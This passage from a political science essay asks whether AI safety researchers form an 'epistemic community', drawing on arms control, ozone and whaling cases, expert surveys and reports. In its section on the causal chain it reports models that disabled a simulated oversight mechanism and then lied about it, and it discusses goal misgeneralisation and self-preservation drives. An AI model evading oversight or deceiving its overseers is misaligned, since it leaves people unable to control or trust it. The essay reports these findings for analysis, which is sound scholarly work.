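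Adler argues that this community had unusual room to shape expectations because nobody had experienced a nuclear war between armed rivals. Leaders could not learn from past cases, so they relied on abstract models. AI safety researchers are in a similar position when they reason about a loss of control that has not happened. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the nuclear models persuaded governments but their accuracy remains untested without a war.

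Adler's design compares periods more than countries. The central ideas appeared in American books and seminars around 1960, before President Kennedy's administration brought several of the people who developed them into government, so they were not simply a justification that officials ordered for a policy they had already made. After 1961, however, the beliefs, the network and the government posts all changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The American government also chose these ideas over rival ones as its basis for negotiation. Adler treats that choice as a political act, like selection in evolution, so his account depends on the government as well as the experts.

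The Soviet half of the story is harder to establish. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument and defended missile defences as a way of saving lives. Five years later his government signed the treaty. Adler interprets this as a sign that the ideas had spread. But missile defence was expensive, and in 1969 the US Senate had narrowly approved an American system that the Soviet Union might have struggled to match, so a Soviet leader who rejected the theory could still have wanted the treaty. Haas and Haas later distinguished between learning and adaptation in this way, and the signing alone doesn't show which one occurred.

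Adler also found that the community was a collection of factions who shared some common ground and faced the same intellectual and political opponents. This fits poorly with Cross's emphasis on internal cohesion. Experts may need to agree only on the measure they are considering, though one case is too little evidence to establish how much agreement is enough.

### Does bargaining explain the treaties?

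In the same 1992 volume, Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, observed that experts can influence a treaty only through negotiation, yet the epistemic community approach contained practically no theory of bargaining. His own field, negotiation analysis, begins with what each party wants and what it expects if the talks fail. The deals that every party prefers to failure make up the zone of possible agreement. Where the outcome falls within that zone depends on tactics, linked issues and how badly each side needs a deal.

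In these terms, an epistemic community is a coalition of "believers" who want a particular policy more than they want money. They try to recruit others until the coalition is large enough to win, by changing what the parties think they stand to gain or lose. If scientists convince a government that ozone loss will cause many cases of skin cancer, having no agreement looks worse to it, so it will accept a wider range of deals.

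In the ozone talks, the Americans first sought an eventual cut in CFCs of about 95 percent, the Europeans preferred something close to a freeze, and the parties settled on half, a figure no atmospheric model had produced. American senators had introduced bills to cut CFCs at home and restrict imports from countries that did not do the same. At a hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether Chafee's bills had helped the negotiations, and Benedick said they had. The threat of trade restrictions makes failure to agree more costly even for a government that doubts the science.

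Sebenius credited the epistemic community approach with helping to explain where the parties' interests come from, and with taking account of perception and learning, which simple models of bargaining leave out. His main complaint was that scholars treat power and knowledge as rival or separable explanations, when the two are bound together in the bargaining itself. Adler and Haas partly accept this in their conclusion to the volume, where they write that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create. They also cite Oran Young's distinction between an early period of discovery, when parties look for joint gains, and the later talks over who pays. A sensible reading is that experts matter most in the period of discovery, which would mean that bargaining decides much of what a treaty finally requires.

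### Experts against organised opposition

Three other studies in the volume show limits to experts' influence. M. J. Peterson studied the International Whaling Commission, which governments set up in 1946 to manage whaling. She distinguished cetologists, the scientists who study whales, from whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. Haas uses her case to explain how an epistemic community differs from an interest group. He argues that if the evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, the experts would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on.

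For much of the International Whaling Commission's early life, the industry got quotas far above what the scientists thought the whales could sustain. The scientists gained influence in the 1960s, after catches collapsed and a special panel of population experts recommended steep cuts. In 1972 the commission followed their advice again and turned down a general moratorium. In 1982, though, it voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling that its scientific committee as a whole had not recommended. By then many countries without whaling fleets had joined, and environmental groups had won over a large part of the public.

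Throughout these decades the cetologists had a formal advisory role, and most of them believed that careful management could allow some hunting. Their access stayed nearly constant while their influence rose and fell, and the biggest change was in the strength of the groups on either side. The case is good evidence that access alone does not secure influence, though slightly weaker than it looks because the scientists also came to disagree more about how much hunting was safe.

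Ethan Kapstein examined the bank regulators of the leading industrial countries, who had met regularly in Basel since the mid-1970s. They shared expertise and a worry that banks held too little capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. Talks on a common minimum made slow progress until January 1987, when the American and British regulators announced a standard of their own. Other countries' banks then risked having to meet rules that their governments had not helped to write, and by December the whole group had agreed on a draft. The network, its meeting place and its general beliefs changed little after the announcement, so the case suggests that shared expertise prepared the way for the agreement but that it took new pressure from two powerful financial centres to bring it about.

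The regulators also differed from Haas's ecologists in that they were already officials, with a duty to protect their own countries' banks. They had ample access to policymaking but were less free to follow their professional judgement.

G. John Ikenberry studied how British and American officials planned the postwar world economy during the Second World War. On trade, the talks ran into a conflict between the State Department's desire for open markets and Britain's system of preferences for its empire. On money, economists led by John Maynard Keynes and the US Treasury's Harry Dexter White found enough common ground for the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund. The two sets of talks covered different subjects but involved the same countries, during the same war and in the same broad political situation.

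Haas describes this as a limiting case, in which experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. This could mean that politicians ignored the experts on trade, or that politics had already divided the experts and kept them from agreeing. In the first case, shared beliefs exist but have no opportunity to influence policy. In the second, political conflict prevents an epistemic community from forming, and the theory needs to explain when politics lets experts agree. Ikenberry's comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because monetary policy was both more technical and less contested than trade. Haas concludes more generally that expert networks influence the form of particular policies, while the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states do what the experts want.

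### Cases chosen after the fact

Most of the founding cases ended in a treaty, and scholars knew this when they chose them. Anyone who studies only agreements will usually find experts who wanted them, and may credit those experts with a result that would have happened anyway. To learn how often expert networks succeed, one would also need to study the networks that failed, which historians write about less often.

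The later literature kept some of this bias. *The role of expertise in governance processes* notes that researchers have paid attention to ozone and climate but relatively neglected forests. Grundmann, in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, notes that diplomats took the Montreal agreement as a model for climate change, but the climate talks were less successful. Climate scientists had an international network, broad agreement on causes and official channels to governments, so by the usual criteria they should have done well. But far more industries depend on fossil fuels than ever depended on CFCs, and no equivalent of DuPont had a replacement ready.

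Defenders of the theory answer that the founding studies compared countries and periods within each case, so the ozone study covers a resistant Britain as well as a willing United States. The volume also included cases in which experts had limited success. Its claim was that expert networks can matter, and a few successes are enough to establish that if the tracing is sound. Haas reports in a later essay, *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, that comparative research in the 1990s found that such communities played a powerful role in several fields besides the environment. Some scholars have since looked for harder cases. Cross cites Jeremy Youde's 2005 article on South Africa, where the government took advice from a rival group of experts who rejected the mainstream science of AIDS.

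These answers work better for the Mediterranean than for the volume as a whole, because of how the contributors classified their groups. Haas counts five epistemic communities in the volume and calls two other groups, Kapstein's regulators and Ikenberry's economists, merely "epistemic-like". Those are the two groups whose stories depend most on power. Reasons for setting them apart included the regulators' official duties, but Benedick and Negroponte had official duties too, and Haas counted them as members of the ozone community. If researchers label groups after they know the outcome, they will leave some failures out of the count.

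The whaling case raises a similar problem with time. Haas lists it with ozone and arms control among the cases in which a community framed the issue early and obtained the outcomes it preferred. That is a fair description of the 1960s, when the cetologists' quotas prevailed, but not of 1982, when the moratorium did. Because the result depends on the end date, fixing that date in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the result afterwards.

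Some more recent work has the same problem. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* repeats a complaint by the political scientists David Toke and Ronald Krebs that such research often takes experts' access to decision-makers for granted. It then checks whether the groups in the space debris talks were epistemic communities, whether the problem was uncertain, whether the groups' members put it on the agenda, and whether governments then adopted what those members wanted. The study concludes that professional and governmental space bodies influenced the UN's guidelines on debris. But a single successful negotiation can meet all four conditions even if governments would have made the same decisions without the experts.

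## Whether AI safety researchers share causal beliefs and standards of evidence

One can judge whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community by asking what they believe, before knowing what they have achieved. People who choose to work on catastrophic risk almost certainly share a moral concern about it. It is less obvious that they agree on how a catastrophe would happen, or on what would count as evidence for their account.

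### The causal chain

The argument starts from the fact that companies keep building AI systems that can do more and work longer without supervision. People could misuse these systems, for example to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The systems could also act against their developers' intentions without anyone being able to stop them, which researchers call loss of control. Either could cause severe harm, and some members think it could cause human extinction. Members also believe that governments and companies can intervene at several points to prevent these harms.

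Harding and Kirk-Giannini outline the usual reasoning for the loss-of-control branch. More capable systems will have more agency, meaning they will take longer sequences of actions towards more distant goals. Those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running. Advocates support this with small examples from machine learning. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in one spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal its trainers did not intend, and they could not have noticed while the coin stayed in the same place.

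The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the coin experiment and gives a more careful version of the argument. It belongs to a series that world leaders requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the report, loss of control requires that systems can undermine human control, that they tend to use that ability, and that people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Someone who doubts one of these conditions can reject the conclusion while accepting the other two.

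The evidence for these conditions is uneven. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control and that it was unclear whether such incidents foreshadow worse ones. The misuse branch has firmer support. Criminals and government-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

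| Link in the chain | Policy meant to break it | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Systems become more capable and work more independently | Slower development | Whether present methods can produce systems that outdo the best human scientists, and how soon |
| People use the systems to do harm | Tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards against misuse | Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how far a lack of materials still holds back weapon makers |
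| Systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend | Research on alignment, and tests for deceptive behaviour | Whether failures in the laboratory foretell worse ones |
| Systems escape human oversight | Monitoring, and limits on what systems can access and do | Whether people could simply switch them off |
| The harm becomes catastrophic | Stronger infrastructure and plans for emergencies | Whether smaller disasters would prompt protective action in time |

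Members can also accept every step of the causal argument and still disagree about policy. Some may doubt that slower development would help because they expect a less careful country or company to take the lead.

### Agreement inside the community and beyond it

Surveys of AI experts show some of these splits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports 111 responses to a survey emailed to about 1,090 people who worked on machine learning or AI safety. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

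| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

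The safety researchers were close to unanimous that the risks are not overstated and that an off switch is not a reliable answer. They were much less sure that AI systems would develop a drive for self-preservation, which is one of the field's main reasons for thinking an off switch might fail. Their average response to that statement was between neutral and agreement, not far above the averages of the other two groups. So they agreed more about the danger than about the mechanism thought to produce it. The wording may explain part of this, since Field asked whether such drives would emerge "spontaneously", and a researcher might expect them to come from training instead.

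Only seven safety researchers appear to have answered this part of the survey, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. An average of 1.29 among seven people means that at least five strongly disagreed, so they did largely agree about the off switch, but the group was tiny. Most of them also came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and people who had trained together might well agree more than members of the community who had never met.

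Field attributes the gap between safety researchers and the other respondents to the others' unfamiliarity with the arguments. Of all the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and people who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also tested the explanation more directly by giving respondents one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or about technology in general, and the fourth was an ordinary news story for comparison. None of the readings changed opinions much. A few minutes of reading is limited exposure to any argument, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would agree if they were better informed.

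Larger surveys show how far the wider profession's views are from the community's. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026 with its panel of more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) and 1,400 members of the public. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert estimated 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly.

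The panelists therefore agreed that faster progress means more danger. The forecasters who gave reasons, optimists and pessimists alike, mostly said that governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the danger would end in catastrophe, because some of them expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. They were much more confident that AI would cause some serious harm. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

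Results also depend heavily on the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Field notes that roughly 40 percent of them gave a catastrophic outcome a chance of more than 10 percent. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a larger survey asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. Both results can be true, because a researcher may give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs, which are already happening. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives response rates of 4 percent for the larger survey and 15 percent for the 2023 one, although AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey and has an interest in the comparison.

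None of this disqualifies AI safety researchers under the 1992 definition, but it makes it harder for officials to treat them as speaking for AI experts in general. Deciding whom to count as a member is also a problem. If membership requires belief in the causal chain, members will agree on it by definition, and no survey could show otherwise. Field avoided this by sorting people by occupation instead of belief, which is the better method even though it left very few safety researchers to study.

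### What counts as good evidence

Two people can hold the same causal belief for different reasons. Field borrows the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which works upwards from failures in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible today. An engineer might regard the coin experiment as evidence and an argument about instrumental convergence as speculation, while a philosopher might think the argument had already made the point clear and the experiment only illustrated it.

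People from both traditions express AI risk as probabilities, but this doesn't give them a shared standard for judging those estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and that each estimate reflects one person's judgement about matters such as how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 150 times the 0.12 percent given by the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters.

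Past accuracy would be one way to decide whom to believe. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions that 169 people had made in 2022 against the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so their records give neither group a reason to defer to the other. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about the end of the century.

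*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of researchers' standards. It tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research as well as experienced people can, which first required measuring how well people agree with each other. Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

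At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Discussion alone did not help, and afterwards researchers agreed with people from outside their own pair 49 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent only when Baig and colleagues kept the judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. For their final set of 92 comparisons, they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and estimated agreement at 77 percent.

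The 77 percent figure overstates how often safety researchers agree in general, because it covers only cases where one researcher had already seen a clear difference. The 53 percent figure may understate it, because the team had already filtered out weak proposals, and small differences in quality are hard for anyone to judge. The team did not repeat the exercise with chemists, economists or researchers in any other field, so there is no way to tell whether safety researchers disagree unusually often. Choosing a promising project is also a different skill from judging whether a finished result is sound, and the second skill is closer to what Haas meant by validating knowledge.

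The reasons for disagreement are more informative than the rates. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these ordinary mistakes. But 23 percent of cases came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and 21 percent came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. The disagreements about future systems concern the same link in the causal chain that Field's safety researchers were lukewarm about.

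Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs stricter standards of evidence than the rest of machine learning. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, but safety researchers must show that it will not do something, even when users try to make it. An average score is of little use for this because the rare failures are what matter.

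Navaie then checked ten papers on alignment for five practices. Nine discussed their remaining uncertainties, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One met his criteria for open materials, and one met his criteria for complete reporting of results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. He coded all ten papers himself, and with so few of them the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent. He presents the figures as a pilot for a larger study. Even so, the lack of independent checking is important, because governments in the ozone case could act on a large assessment that drew on many laboratories, whereas an official who reads an alignment paper will often have to rely on the team that wrote it.

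The pilot also found that all the papers on robustness and on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to expose its faults, reported worst-case results. None of the papers on the other two topics, training with human feedback and the inner workings of models, did so. Safety researchers seem to share standards within a specialism more than across the whole community.

On this evidence, safety researchers share some habits, such as admitting uncertainty and giving probabilities, but not a procedure for settling disputes. The community therefore meets Haas's condition of shared notions of validity only weakly, and less well than his condition of shared causal beliefs.

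### How the International AI Safety Report records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is the most serious attempt to provide such a procedure. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and more than 30 people write it. Outside specialists review early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

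The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) required the first edition's writers to state clearly where experts agreed and to explain where and why they did not. If the panel could not reach consensus, the chair decided, and members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. An agreed statement is therefore one that the writers and the chair accepted after hearing objections, without a vote. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government.

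The 2026 text deals with disagreement mostly in its main argument. On loss of control, it states that some experts find the scenarios implausible while others think them likely enough to deserve attention, and it attributes the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. Both sides can endorse this passage because it describes their disagreement without taking a position. The text also lists what is unknown, concluding, for example, that there is not enough evidence to tell whether the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into a risk of losing control.

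This process shows that people with opposed views can agree on how to describe a dispute. It is weaker evidence that AI safety researchers share beliefs, since many contributors are not part of that community, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is best understood as a normal technology. The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which its predecessor covered, and deals only with risks from the most advanced systems, the risks that most concern the AI safety community.

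The International AI Safety Report's rules forbid policy recommendations, so it can support members' diagnosis of the problem but not their view of which policies would solve it. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. It leaves policymakers to decide how much evidence is enough to justify action, which is itself a question about standards of evidence.

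### The withdrawal test

Haas's whaling example suggests testing whether AI safety researchers would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. This requires a falsifiable causal claim, evidence that refutes it, and a record of what its believers did next. AI safety researchers have made many claims, but few cases meet all three conditions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the closest thing to a systematic record. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute reports asking its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15 percent raised it by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than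 a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

So some forecasters do revise their forecasts, in both directions. But most of these people are not AI safety researchers, and they were forecasting the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad. The evidence of those months also tended to support the first link of the chain, so believers in rapid progress had no reason to withdraw. In spring 2026 the panelists expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had managed just over three hours.

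In a smaller case, a critic who writes as titotal pointed out a flaw in how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented one result when it launched the panel. The question had in effect asked panelists to predict how the panel would judge the outcome, but the institute had reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. It revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. One would hope to see this kind of public correction, made in response to an outsider's argument, from people who take evidence seriously. However, it did not concern any belief about how AI might cause a catastrophe, and nobody had to leave a debate because of it.

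These cases cannot settle whether the community would pass, and the test may never be decisive, because many members think even a small chance of extinction is worth working to prevent. A researcher who lowered her estimate from 20 percent to 2 percent could consistently keep lobbying for the same laws, because her principled belief would still give her a reason to do so after she had lost most of her confidence in the causal belief. In the whaling case, by contrast, scientists who learned that whales were plentiful would have had no reason to keep lobbying.

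The test would work better if members said in advance what would change their minds. Bengio and colleagues' three conditions suggest some candidates, such as a long halt in the growth of capabilities, or good evidence that more capable systems are less inclined to evade oversight. The misuse branch is easier to check, because researchers can compare how novices perform a laboratory task with and without a model's help. If the model made no difference, its developer would have good reason to relax the model's safeguards. But the result would not refute the same worry about the next model, and a researcher who expects each generation to be more capable than the last could keep applying the claim to the next one indefinitely.

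## Whether AI safety is an expert network, an interest group or a movement

A researcher who stopped expecting an AI catastrophe might go on lobbying for the same laws, so the withdrawal test may never separate experts from campaigners in this field. Haas also has a simpler way to distinguish political groups, by the kinds of belief their members share. On that basis, a university laboratory, a grant-maker and a protest group concerned with AI safety belong in different categories, even though many of the people in them know one another.

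### Haas's table

Haas sorts groups by whether their members share principled beliefs and whether they share causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community share both. Members of an interest group or a social movement share only principled beliefs. People who march together against poverty, for example, may disagree about whether low wages, bad schools or high rents cause it. Members of a discipline or profession share only causal beliefs. Economists, for example, can share methods for working out what a tax will do without agreeing on whether it is fair. Legislators and members of government agencies share neither.

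A second version of the table compares the groups by their knowledge and interests. Epistemic communities and disciplines both have a body of knowledge that their members accept, but the members of a discipline have no common interest in how it is used in policy. Interest groups and movements have a common interest, but their knowledge is disputed or absent.

According to Haas, members of a profession follow its code of conduct and seldom limit themselves to work that fits their values, whereas members of an epistemic community tend to choose work, and join groups, that reflect their principled beliefs. Government agencies, he argues, act largely to protect their missions and budgets. Haas also expects an epistemic community's shared beliefs to outweigh the pressure on members to give advice that suits senior policymakers or helps their own careers. AI safety is a hard test of this prediction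 because many of the field's experts work for the companies they worry about.

### Where the parts of AI safety belong

| Part of the AI safety world | Shared values? | Shared causal beliefs? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning academics in general | No | They share methods but disagree about catastrophe | Discipline |
| Academic and nonprofit researchers on catastrophic risk | Yes | More about the danger than about the mechanism | Epistemic community |
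| Company safety teams | Probably | Much as above | Epistemic community, inside a business with its own interests |
| Think tanks | Often | Varies between staff | Epistemic community where staff have recognised expertise |
| Funders | Yes | Mostly | None |
| Political campaign groups | Yes | Mostly | Interest group |
| Protest groups | Yes | Organisers mostly, supporters less so | Social movement |

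The first two rows rest on Field's survey. The others need some explanation.

Funders don't fit the table because their authority comes from money. The staff of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, may share all the researchers' beliefs, and they influence which questions researchers study. But officials don't usually consult a grant-maker for its recognised expertise in AI. Think tanks vary more. A lawyer who specialises in export controls has the kind of expertise Cross wanted researchers to count, but the fellows the Horizon Institute places in Congress reportedly don't all share the community's outlook.

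The organisers of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, mostly share safety researchers' causal beliefs, although Haas assumed that movements lack shared causal beliefs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the ideas of very different people to one "doomer" canon, which it says inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI and also motivated a violent attack. It reports that PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally" and that some people outside the movement celebrated it. Despite their shared beliefs, PauseAI's organisers do not form an epistemic community because few outsiders recognise them as experts. Their newer supporters fit Haas's idea of a movement better, since they may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

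Some organisations belong in several rows. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, publishes technical research. In 2023 it also gathered signatures for a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that it helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most advanced models and made them liable for certain harms. Haas would not disqualify it for drafting a bill, because he lists formulating policies and building coalitions among the activities of epistemic communities. It therefore makes more sense to classify people's activities than the organisations that employ them.

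### How the community keeps itself going

Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, treat the AI safety community as a single epistemic community and ask how it develops and maintains itself. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed says they began with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to causes like AI safety until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Most of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Many had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

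The team studied four sites where the community does its work. The first is online forums and career services, which recruit people and direct them to jobs. The website 80,000 Hours ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. The second is forecasting, which turns speculation about future AI into dates and probabilities that people can debate. In the third, researchers publish papers, often on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on them. The fourth is prize competitions, which attract more people to problems that the organisers have chosen.

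Each of these sites supplies the others with people and ideas. Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company, and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She realises that one community has informed most of her major decisions and increasingly influences what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), which hosted a talk by Ahmed, members call this work "field-building".

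This is good evidence that the community is cohesive, which Cross thinks matters most for persuasion. But the paper cannot show that the community meets Haas's definition, because it uses a looser one, from a 2022 work by Hendrik Schopmans, that leaves out causal beliefs and the policy enterprise. A church with a settled way of interpreting its scriptures could meet the looser definition. So could PauseAI, if its members shared a way of judging claims about AI, even if nobody regarded them as experts.

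Ahmed's remarks suggest that the community would have more trouble meeting the parts of Haas's definition that Schopmans's omits. She told Overthink that the community's members are very divided about regulation, and that those who want to stop AI development until there are proper safeguards are not especially well funded. She had also met people who wore clothes with effective altruist slogans but said they did not really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. It is therefore risky to infer anyone's beliefs from their membership.

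Schopmans has a reason for using the term broadly. His later work on AI governance traces who first defined the problem, and campaigners as well as scientists competed to define it. Haas's narrower meaning is needed to find out whether officials followed expertise in particular.

### A rival network of experts

The AI safety community's best-known rivals are AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI is already causing, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. On the simple view of the field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine, this work would count as AI safety. In practice, the two groups have different values and methods. Safety researchers regard alignment mainly as a problem of control and usually test a system by attacking it to make it fail. Ethics researchers regard alignment as a problem of justice and audit a system's effects on different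 groups of people.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

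Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of the co-authorship links joined two authors from the same camp. The camps are of similar size, so the figure would have been about 50 percent if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. This is strong evidence of separation, but the figure may exaggerate it. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 percent had used terms from both fields and so belonged to neither camp exclusively. Roytburg and Miller also give separate same-camp rates of 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The three figures are exactly consistent with each other if every counted link joins members of just two groups, so the calculation seems either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to one side.

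Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, but with the labels shuffled at random the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific researchers write with a great many others, which has little to do with the dispute. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected by a chain of five co-authorships or fewer, against 21.5 percent with shuffled labels, which suggests a real but modest distance between the camps.

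Ethics researchers have as good a claim to form an epistemic community as safety researchers do. They publish at the same leading conferences in similar numbers, and they have their own values, causal beliefs and policy aims. This matters for the theory because officials who want advice about AI can choose between two groups of experts. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which analyses a manifesto for each of three outlooks, adds accelerationists, who regard early regulation as a threat to innovation. When a government follows the safety researchers' advice, its preference for them over the others needs some explanation besides uncertainty about AI, which was the same for all three groups.

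Co-authorship is weak evidence of why the camps are separate. Researchers in every field tend to write with people who work on the same topic, so heart specialists and cancer specialists might look just as divided. Roytburg and Miller don't compare the camps with groups in other fields. Co-authors can also disagree about extinction, and researchers can read each other closely for years without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the camps. They mention the broad support for the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research, which suggests that the two sides' policy aims overlap more than their co-authors do.

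They also left out preprints, which authors post before peer review, partly because such papers might not represent the field properly. But much of the AI safety community publishes only in preprints and forum posts. The keywords may also bring in people who protect AI systems against tampering and have no view about catastrophe. The "safety" camp in the study therefore differs somewhat from the AI safety community, with fewer policy specialists and probably more sceptics.

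Bareis and colleagues had the same difficulty. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, kept 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. They found a fragmented literature whose bold claims often lacked support, and some articles tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. This would be strong evidence against shared causal beliefs if these were the writers who advise governments. But Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work because blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so their review is better evidence of how the subject has fared in academic journals than of what the community believes.

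### The charge of insularity

Critics say the community avoids outside scrutiny. Transformer makes this complaint most fully in its article on the field's insularity. Many alignment researchers post their findings first on LessWrong, a forum popular with the rationalist movement. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Krueger, the professor who described academics' old attitude to the field, once asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

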